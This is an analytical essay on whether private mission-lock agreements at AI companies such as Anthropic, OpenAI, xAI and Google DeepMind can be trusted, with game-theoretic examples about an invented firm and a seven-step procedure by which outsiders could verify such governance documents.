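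Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a secret contract between a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a manager, can work as a commitment. It can't if the two have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them, such as motivating the manager. In that case, outsiders know the owner could have changed the contract without their knowledge, so they assume its terms are whatever suits the owner best and act as if it did not exist.

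The same reasoning applies to a mission lock. Suppose Ostler AI, the invented company, keeps its lock in a private agreement with trustees who would agree to remove it if asked. An engineer who cares about safety is considering a job there. Hiring her is worth 5 to Ostler, and undoing the lock is worth 3, whether or not she joins. For her, the job is worth 4 more than her current one if the lock holds and 6 less if it doesn't.

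| | The engineer joins | The engineer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Ostler keeps the lock | Ostler 5, engineer 4 | Ostler 0, engineer 0 |
| Ostler undoes the lock | Ostler 8, engineer −6 | Ostler 3, engineer 0 |

If the engineer can see whether Ostler has kept the lock, she joins only if it is in place. Ostler gets 5 by keeping it and 3 by undoing it, so Ostler keeps the lock. If she can't see, undoing the lock gets Ostler 3 more than keeping it, whether or not she joins. She works this out and declines. Ostler ends up with 3 instead of 5 and the engineer with 0 instead of 4, so secrecy leaves both worse off even though it gives Ostler more freedom.

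Showing her the agreement once would not solve the problem, because Ostler and its trustees could amend it privately after she has left her old job, raising Ostler's payoff from 5 to 8. She needs to know either that they can't do this or that she would hear about it in time to refuse the job.

Now suppose the trustees would never agree to remove the lock, but the engineer doesn't know them and assumes they would. She declines, and Ostler gets 0, its worst result in the table. The lock binds Ostler without reassuring anyone. It still protects the public from Ostler's future managers, but it can't persuade a competitor to slow down. If Ostler has secretly bound itself to pause when its models become too dangerous, a competitor that would have joined a pause it knew about has no reason to stop, and Ostler pauses alone.

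Real outsiders are rarely certain whether the lock will hold. With these payoffs, the engineer should join if she thinks it is more than 60% likely to hold. A regulator might need far more confidence. If the regulator gains 4 by skipping an inspection when the lock is real and loses 96 when it isn't, it should skip the inspection only if it is more than 96% sure the lock is real.

Katz expected that the conditions for his result would usually fail, and when they do, terms that the parties adopted for ordinary reasons can still commit the agent. Outsiders can therefore believe in a hidden clause if the signatories would have wanted it anyway. An unpublished clause that keeps founders in control should be easier to believe than one that lets trustees dismiss them. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which players take turns and both sides can sign contracts,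 where secret contracts have more scope to affect the outcome. A secret lock can therefore influence outsiders, but the analysis doesn't tell them whether a particular company has one.

The models also leave out honesty. Some directors keep promises because they made them, and others because they fear a leak. An outsider who knows the directors well may reasonably trust a mission lock she hasn't read, though her trust is then more in the directors than in the lock.

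### Reasons for keeping the documents private

Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, and the strongest is commercial secrecy. A chip supplier that learned what Ostler paid a competing supplier could use the figure in its next negotiation, while outsiders would learn almost nothing about the mission from the price. Ostler can black out the price and publish the rest, as Anthropic did in its S-1. Redaction works less well for a number that affects both business and safety, such as a revenue target that funding depends on. Even then, Ostler could disclose whether a delay for safety reasons counts as missing the target.

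Confidentiality also helps investors bargain candidly. A fund that gives up its vote on removing trustees may not want the next start-up to demand the same. That is a good reason to keep drafts and emails private, and perhaps the whole deal until it closes, but a weaker reason to withhold the signed amendment clause. Later investors need to know about the clause, and a lock is more secure if they buy their shares knowing they can't remove it.

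Trustees may need protection from outside pressure. In 2019 Google announced an AI ethics council and named its eight members. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that the council lasted barely more than a week amid controversy over several of them. Anonymous members might have kept their posts, but the objections were to the people, so publishing the council's rules would have done it no harm. A company can publish the trustees' powers and the vote needed to remove them, and keep their deliberations private. Hiding their names as well would stop outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest, and it would not protect the trustees from the company's own managers, who know who they are.

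A published agreement could also help a hostile bidder. If abolishing Ostler's special share takes 85% of the votes and one stockholder owns 16%, the bidder would know that it needs that stockholder's support. However, private companies usually restrict the sale of their shares, so a hostile bid is hardest before a listing, which is when companies keep these agreements secret. A takeover defence also works partly by discouraging bidders, which it can't do if they don't know about it. If the agreement contains a serious weakness, the managers and investors who have read it can already use it.

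A company may want freedom to repair a new design, as Anthropic did when it called its trust an experiment. Publishing amendments still allows such repairs but makes them riskier. Journalists may treat a sensible correction as a retreat, and stockholders may quote the old wording in a lawsuit, so directors could decide to leave a bad clause alone. Ostler could reduce this risk by publishing each amendment within 30 days, with its reasons. Outsiders would then be up to a month behind rather than years, though a month is still a long time at an AI company.

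These arguments justify withholding a good deal of text, but they do little to justify withholding the amendment clause, the votes it requires, or the fact that somebody has used it.

### Fisch's case against private governance

In *Stealth Governance*, Jill Fisch (2022) would go further than partial publication and confine governance arrangements to the charter and bylaws. She accepts that shareholder agreements are useful for arranging investors' economic rights at start-ups, but objects to using them to govern the company because this sacrifices standardization, transparency and accountability.

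She is most concerned about "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, because they affect many people without the disclosure rules and share prices that public companies face. OpenAI, still unlisted in December 2026, is one of them, with a valuation of more than $800 billion.

Before Anthropic's listing, Fisch's rule would have required its charter or bylaws to define "Founders" and list the decisions that needed approval from the investors' director. The rule would be less useful to outsiders if a private company put these terms in unpublished bylaws. It might also not cover a trust agreement, which is not a shareholder agreement in the usual sense, and it probably would not cover funding conditions.

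Defenders of private agreements can reply that the investors who sign them have good lawyers and know what they are accepting. That is a fair answer to an investor who later complains, but not to members of the public, who are supposed to benefit from a mission lock but never sign one.

Small stockholders have limited means of finding out more. Fisch's *Private Ordering and the Role of Shareholder Agreements* begins with a 2020 case in which a stockholder of the e-cigarette maker Juul tried to inspect its records under the law of California, where it had its headquarters. A Delaware court held that he had only the inspection rights that Delaware law gave him. Stockholders of Delaware companies therefore can't use another state's law to avoid Delaware's recent limits on inspection.

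### DeepMind's agreement with Google

When Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders obtained the promise of an ethics board and a ban on military use. Alex Turner's essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, as saying the acquisition agreement specified that nobody would use technology "coming out of DeepMind" for military or intelligence purposes. Press reports in 2019 described another document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the board control of any AGI the lab built. Neither company has published the text.

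Outsiders began guessing at the board's purpose almost at once. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether it was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity, and whether Google was building a robot army or just improving its search engine. More than three years later, the board's members and the subjects they discussed were still a mystery, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). Sources also disagree about when the board first met, with Silicon Republic putting it in early 2016 and Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, in August 2015.

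The board met only once, TIME reported in 2024, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles, a public policy for the whole company. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI research team.

The AI Principles were easier to read than the 2014 agreement but also weaker. They ruled out AI for weapons but not sales to armed forces, and Google could change them on its own. Google dropped the weapons ban in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

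DeepMind's employees were in a similar position to the engineer considering Ostler. Turner, then a research scientist there, had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Turner learned of the Pentagon deal from a group chat, because Google had not announced it to staff. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher who believed many colleagues still didn't know about it. More than 580 Google employees later signed a letter against the deal, and Turner resigned in June.

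Turner concludes that DeepMind "broke its founding promise". That is fair if Hassabis described the promise accurately, since Google now supplies the US military with models that DeepMind helped to build. Whether Google also broke a contract is harder to establish. The known facts fit at least four explanations:

- The ban was binding, and Google breached it.
- Google and the founders privately amended or waived the ban at some point after 2014.
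- The ban was narrower than Hassabis's description, and did not cover models like Gemini that the merged lab built later.
- The ban was not enforceable, or the people who could enforce it chose not to. Sellers normally enforce a buyer's promises, and in this case some of the sellers had gone to work for the buyer.

Anyone who could read the agreement and its amendments could probably rule out two or three of these explanations in an afternoon. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the lock failed because Google ignored it, because the parties undid it, or because it was weak from the start. They also don't know who served on the board, what formal powers it had, or whether anyone formally dissolved it.

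Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since Google's public council did no better and its public principles did not last either. But when Google changed the principles, employees could compare the versions and object, and some, including Turner, did. By contrast, no outsider can say even roughly when the 2014 ban stopped restraining Google.

Hassabis came to rely on trust and personal influence instead of documents. He told his biographer that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anybody's good faith, but had decided to build real trust and have a seat at the table. Turner thinks the seat achieved little, though he allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders can't check whether he did, and such influence lasts only as long as the person holds the seat. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Google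 gave nobody else the chief executive title. Some DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, but this promise, too, has no published text.

### How much suspicion a refusal justifies

Stein-Perlman took Anthropic's silence about its trust as a sign of weak terms. That inference depends on how much more often companies with weak mission locks refuse to publish their terms than companies with strong ones do. If both refuse almost every time, a refusal is almost no evidence of weak terms.

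Suppose the engineer starts out 70% confident that Ostler's lock is strong and asks to see the whole agreement. Perhaps 60% of companies with strong locks would refuse, out of habit or for the reasons above, and 90% of companies with weak locks would refuse. If Ostler refuses, her confidence should fall to about 61%, which is just enough for her to take the job.

She then asks only for the amendment clause, the votes it requires and the date of the last change. Companies with strong locks have few good reasons to withhold these, so perhaps only 20% of them would refuse, while 90% of companies with weak locks still would. If she had started with this request, a refusal would have cut her confidence in the lock from 70% to about 34%, and she should have declined the job. The percentages are invented, but a refusal generally reveals more when the request is narrow and harmless.

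The company's earlier conduct matters too. Silence means little if nobody has asked, but it means more if the company uses the lock to recruit staff or to argue against regulation. Withdrawing an offer to show documents, as OpenAI did, is worse than never making one, because somebody had to decide to withdraw it. The hardest refusal to excuse is refusing to say whether anyone has changed the safeguard since the company last described it, because a yes or no would not reveal any prices or expose any trustee to pressure.

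Suspicion of this kind can justify turning down a job or asking harder questions, but not accusing a company of having undone its lock. For some decisions, the suspicion hardly matters. The regulator who needs to be 96% sure could not have relied on Ostler's lock even before Ostler refused anything, when confidence in the lock was 70%, so the regulator has to read the agreement or act as if it did not exist.

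## What an outside observer needs in order to verify a lock

A regulator who demands to read the agreement still has to know which agreement to read, whether the copy is current, and whether another document overrides it. The check has seven steps: collect the documents, confirm that the set is complete and current, trace the amendment routes, count the votes, identify the people in key posts, learn who would hear of a change, and find out who can sue. Each step is complete when the outsider gets an answer, whether or not it is reassuring, so an outsider can finish all seven and conclude that the lock is weak.

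### Collecting the documents

The outsider starts with the charter, because anyone can buy a copy. They list every agreement it names and every term it leaves another document to define, ask for those documents, and repeat the process with each one until they find no new documents. In October 2026, loops had to stop at the Voting Agreement because it was private. The outsider needs a signed copy of each document, since summaries omit terms and drafts change. Lawyers often label the final text, and Rijo found the words "Execution Version" on Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic. An outsider who misses a document may mistake the strictest public rule for the whole lock, like someone who has read only the charter of Ostler AI, the invented company.

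An outside observer has to look beyond corporate papers. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a power that Anthropic's trust gets from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other companies' systems, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This power is close to a direct veto, and may be what the Wall Street Journal meant when it wrote that the trust could block important decisions. Someone who read only the charter and the trust agreement could miss it. But a policy is usually easier to change than a charter. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic retreated from earlier commitments to pause, a step that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges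 it to reverse.

Other texts sound like safeguards but bind nobody. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but as Ortutay points out, the motto had no legal force. The outsider should therefore note who, if anyone, has to obey each document.

### Confirming that the set is complete and current

The best evidence of a Delaware charter is a new certified copy and a long-form certificate of good standing, which lists the documents on the company's file. Secondhand copies go out of date. When Willison compared Anthropic's purpose clauses in February 2026, he used a shared folder of charters that Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state, the latest of which dated from 2024. Anyone who relied on that folder that autumn would have missed the September amendment.

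Private agreements are not filed with the state, so an outsider depends on the parties to keep a clear record. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, provides a good model. It published an amendment to its trust agreement with a "conformed copy", a full text that incorporates the changes (Oversight Board, 2023). Where the parties deleted a clause, they put "Intentionally Omitted" in its place, so the later clauses keep their numbers and a reader can see that something was removed. The full text also lets a reader check the exact wording. The trust's funders commit only that they and their platforms "intend to follow" the board's content decisions, and a summary might easily have dropped the word "intend".

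An outsider can't rule out a side letter from the record alone, even a tidy one. The closest thing to proof is a signed statement that none exists, from the people who would know. Without one, the outsider can describe the documents they have read but should not present them as the whole lock.

### Tracing the routes and counting the votes

For each document, the outsider lists everyone whose consent is needed to amend it, waive it, end it or avoid it through a merger. Most of this information is in the amendment and termination clauses, but the outsider also needs to check how the parties can change the amendment clause itself. The outsider then checks whether some of the people on the list control others.

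Changing Ostler's trust agreement requires the consent of two of the three trustees, three of the five directors and the largest investor. The trustees freely choose two of the directors, so they can supply two of the three board votes themselves. In practice, the change needs four consents rather than six: two trustees, one other director and the investor. An outsider who doesn't check who appoints the directors will overestimate how many independent people must agree.

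To count votes, an outsider needs a list of who owns the shares and a definition of which shares count. A private company's stock ledger lists the owners, and a listed company's prospectus and later proxy statements show at least the largest holdings. The definition is in the agreement. According to Sharma, outside stockholders who want to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement need 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares", which exclude the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the threshold is about one billion, but wrongly including the Class F share's 10.04 billion votes would raise it to about two billion.

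### Identifying the people in key posts

An outside observer needs a dated list of trustees, directors and committee members that shows who chose each person, when their term ends and what other ties they have to the company. Without it, the observer may mistake a manager's ally for an independent guardian.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Kahn reports that one of them, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with management, so outsiders should check whether the trust agreement requires a waiting period before a trustee can take a job there. Anthropic also has a say in who becomes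 a trustee. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, it said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust's design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

An outside observer also needs to know who sits on the board's committees, because committees often do the detailed work. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell at the time of the S-1. The trust seems to have chosen both, which is mildly reassuring about the lock, but an outsider who looked only at the full board would not have known this.

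### Learning who would hear of a change

The outsider next uses the notice clauses and filing rules to record, for each document, who must be notified of an amendment, how soon, and whether the public is also told. A listed company normally has to publish a charter amendment within four business days, but may be able to keep a change to a trust agreement quiet for much longer. People who skip this step tend to assume that nothing has changed if they hear nothing, which is how court papers kept citing xAI's old status for a year after xAI gave it up.

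If nobody has to tell the public about changes, an outsider can only keep checking, by ordering a new copy of the charter every few months and asking the company in writing each year whether anyone has amended or waived the private terms.

### Finding out who can sue

The enforcement clause and the relevant statute determine who can enforce the lock. At Anthropic, the trustees, the company and the Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, can each enforce the trust agreement independently. Outside stockholders must hold a 10% stake continuously for at least a year before they sue and keep it until the case is over. At the offer price of $83, one billion shares would cost $83 billion. An investor who first bought in the November 2026 listing could not qualify until November 2027. Amazon and Google own more than 10% of the company, but probably don't qualify through their Class N stock, because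 it has no general vote.

The threshold matters most when the insiders agree. Suppose the trustees neglected one of their duties and the founders didn't object. The company could sue, but the trustees choose most of its directors. That would leave the outside stockholders, and few besides the largest fund managers could reach the threshold. An outsider who knew only that stockholders "can enforce" the agreement would overestimate the chance of a lawsuit.

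The directors are easier to challenge than the trustees. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling in which a Delaware court confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation have a balancing duty. At a listed company, stockholders with $2 million of shares can sue over that duty, but suing doesn't necessarily let them enforce the trustees' instructions.

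### If a company will not publish everything

OpenAI still keeps its safety committee's contract private, and a start-up that copied Anthropic's design could keep its trust agreement private too. Several measures could make up for some of the undisclosed text.

Partial publication is the simplest option, but the company chooses which passages to publish. An amendment clause may look strict even though a definition on another page excludes most of the votes. A useful extract therefore includes the amendment clause, every definition it relies on, and the headings of any withheld sections, so readers can at least see which subjects are missing.

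An extract can't show that no other agreement affects the lock, so an outside observer also needs a signed statement that none does. A promise that nothing "amends" the trust agreement would still allow waivers, and the company can't vouch for a letter between two stockholders that it has never seen. In a stronger version, the company, the trustees, the founders and the largest investors would state that they know of no agreement, waiver or understanding, written or oral, that affects who chooses the directors or who can change the lock. If they signed it every year, a missing signature would be a warning. The observer would still be relying on their honesty, but a false statement would expose the signatories to much more trouble than silence, and at a listed company it could support a fraud case.

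A law firm can give a formal opinion that an agreement is valid, or that changing it requires a particular vote. The firm normally accepts the company's account of the facts, so its opinion is better evidence about the law than about whether a side letter exists. The opinion also usually names the people entitled to rely on it, who do not include the public.

The 2023 article by Morley and colleagues, though not a formal opinion, is a fair test of how far a lawyer's description can replace the text. The filed agreement confirms what they wrote about stockholders' right to enforce it, but if the figures were the same in 2023, they left out what makes that right so hard to use. Two of the three authors are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which is listed on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 as one of the law firms for the listing. This is not improper, but a description from a firm that had not helped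 design the trust would be more useful to an outsider.

An auditor could compare the signed agreements with the board minutes and the stock ledger, then attest publicly that nobody had amended the trust agreement that year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that readers of any AI audit need to know who did the work, what they examined and what they excluded, and that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it helped design the controls it assesses. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in higher standards for them, but her conditions are sensible. They matter especially for a mission lock, because an auditor who reviews only the trust agreement could truthfully report no problems while a side letter undermined the agreement.

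Advance notice of amendments is the only one of these measures that would let outsiders object in time. Ostler could promise to publish every amendment 30 days before it takes effect. Because it could break that promise, it would do better to write the requirement into the amendment clause, so that an unpublished amendment has no legal effect. The parties would then have a reason to publish, since none of them could rely on a secret change in court. The requirement would also have to cover waivers and changes to the clause itself. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate notice of material changes to promised protections, and a large customer might get this notice from a company that would refuse it to a journalist.

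If Ostler would agree to only two measures, the outsider should ask for the extract and this notice condition. Together, they show who can change the lock, and they make a secret change hard to use. The annual statement would come next because it covers side letters, the main thing the first two measures don't cover.

### A fingerprint of the text

A company can also commit itself to a text without showing it, by publishing the file's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a code calculated from its contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Anyone with the same file gets the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to a long document. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. For example, the code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added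 to the sentence it begins ef537f25.

Suppose Ostler publishes the fingerprint of its trust agreement on 1 March. In September it lets a regulator read the agreement in confidence, and the regulator calculates the fingerprint of that copy. The two fingerprints will match only if the copy is identical to the version Ostler fingerprinted for the March publication.

| What Ostler did | Do the fingerprints match? | Does the copy show the real lock? |
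|---|---|---|
| Left everything alone | Yes | Yes |
| Changed 85% to 58% in the agreement and showed the new version | No | Yes, but it is not the lock of 1 March |
| Corrected a spelling mistake | No | Yes |
| Signed a separate two-page amendment in June and showed only the original | Yes | No |
| Signed a side letter in February and never mentioned it | Yes | No |

A match proves that the regulator is reading the text Ostler fingerprinted on 1 March, but not that the text is complete or still in force. The June amendment and the February side letter are separate files, so neither changes the agreement's fingerprint. The spelling correction, by contrast, produces a mismatch even though it doesn't affect the mission.

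Ostler could do better by fingerprinting each of its governance agreements and a numbered list of them all, and by publishing the signed statement described above. The fingerprints would not reveal the February side letter if Ostler left it off the list, but if the letter later leaked, anyone with the list could show that Ostler had omitted it and that the statement was false.

Short texts need an extra precaution. If Ostler fingerprinted only the sentence containing the threshold, and outsiders could guess its standard wording, they could find the percentage within 50 attempts by trying every whole number from 51 to 100. Ostler can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the sentence before calculating the code, and keeping the string secret until it reveals the sentence.

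Fingerprints are easy to produce and they protect commercial secrets, but they mainly help people who will eventually see the text, such as a regulator or a court. An engineer deciding whether to take a job at Ostler learns almost nothing from a 64-character fingerprint.

### Existing outside checks

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a regular outside review of company structure, which one of its 37 indicators covers. That indicator rightly covers legally binding mechanisms that limit managers or shareholders, but its entries on Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on the companies' own announcements. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

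The Anthropic entry shows the risk. The institute carried it over from the summer 2025 edition, and it still described the trust's board majority as due within four years. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, the trust already had the right to elect a majority. The entry also listed five trustees, though probably only three were in office. The xAI entry is better because it draws on charter amendments that LASST had already uncovered, so the institute has examined governing documents in at least one case.

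The index's grades reveal little about the lock. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and xAI an F, but three of the four indicators in that category concern whistleblowing, and the reviewers could weight them as they liked. The institute also sends companies a survey, with sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. It could easily add a question about when anyone last amended the mission lock. Anthropic's filing came after the July edition, so the next edition can use the trust agreement itself.

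In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic assesses whether it is serving its purpose. The report is not an outside check, and it is not about the rules that protect that purpose. The trustees' commentary could become more useful to outsiders if it listed each year the amendments the trustees had approved, the notices they had received and the powers they had used. Few other people could provide this list, and it need not include commercial secrets.

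Independent evaluators would mainly examine a company's models and conduct. Gadinis thinks monitoring is the part of Anthropic's governance that needs the most work. He points to five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding to FTX, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. He writes that Anthropic is working on an evaluator, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as accepting embedded evaluators even if Anthropic's competitors don't. Embedded evaluators might see whether managers ignore a trustee's warning, which no agreement could show. But they wouldn't necessarily read the trust agreement or look for side letters unless their terms of appointment included that task.

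SEC staff review registration statements to see whether investors have the information they need, and can demand changes, but they do not certify that a mission lock works. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

The newest check is the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each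 should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Desai found that the accord does not define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent.

None of the dated commitments mentions charters, trust agreements or voting rights, so an auditor could meet all of them by examining a company's models and controls without reading its governing documents. The board committee does give an auditor one reason to read them. Its members' independence depends partly on who can appoint and remove them, so assessing it seriously would require reading the charter and, at Anthropic, the trust agreement.

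### The procedure applied to three companies

The table shows how much of each step an outsider can complete from the public record as of early December 2026. xAI has not been a benefit corporation since May 2024, so the table applies the steps to its former status.

xAI and Anthropic each have three steps marked as met, although xAI's lock was weak. It was easy to check because a public statute and public articles contained nearly all of it. OpenAI's lock is stronger on paper than xAI's was, and much harder to check. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public".

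| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI's former status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the documents | **Partly met.** The charter, bylaws, trust agreement and founder agreement are public. Contracts that the company did not sign may not be. | **Partly met.** The charter and the memorandum with California are public. The safety committee's contract and founding resolution are not. | **Met.** The status was in the public articles. |
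| Confirm that the set is complete and current | **Partly met.** The filed texts are recent, but nobody has publicly certified that no other agreement affects the lock. | **Unmet.** Outsiders can renew their copy of the charter, but have no full list of the private agreements. | **Met.** Nevada listed each amendment for anyone who checked. |
| Trace the amendment routes | **Met.** Outsiders can trace them in the filed charter and agreements, though not any private waivers. | **Partly met.** The charter's main protections are known, but not the terms for changing the committee's contract. | **Met.** Nevada's statute required two-thirds of every class of shares. |
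| Count the votes | **Partly met.** The largest holdings are public, but some voting arrangements between holders may be private. | **Partly met.** OpenAI published the main stakes at the restructuring, and later share issues have changed them. | **Unmet.** The share register was private. |
| Identify the people in key posts | **Met.** The names of trustees and directors, and the rules for choosing them, are public. | **Partly met.** The directors' names are public, but the full rules for choosing the Foundation's own board may not be. | **Partly met.** State filings named directors, but not who had chosen them. |
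| Learn who would hear of a change | **Partly met.** The public would soon hear of a charter change, but perhaps not of a change to the trust or founder agreement. | **Partly met.** California's attorney general gets advance notice of a change of control. The public has no such right. | **Unmet.** Shareholders voted on the change, but nobody had to announce it. |
| Find out who can sue | **Met.** Trustees, the company, the Founder LLC and outside holders of 10% can enforce the trust agreement. | **Partly met.** The attorneys general and some stockholders have claims, but the private contracts may create or limit others. | **Partly met.** The statute gave the intended beneficiaries no claim. Private agreements may have limited what shareholders could do. |
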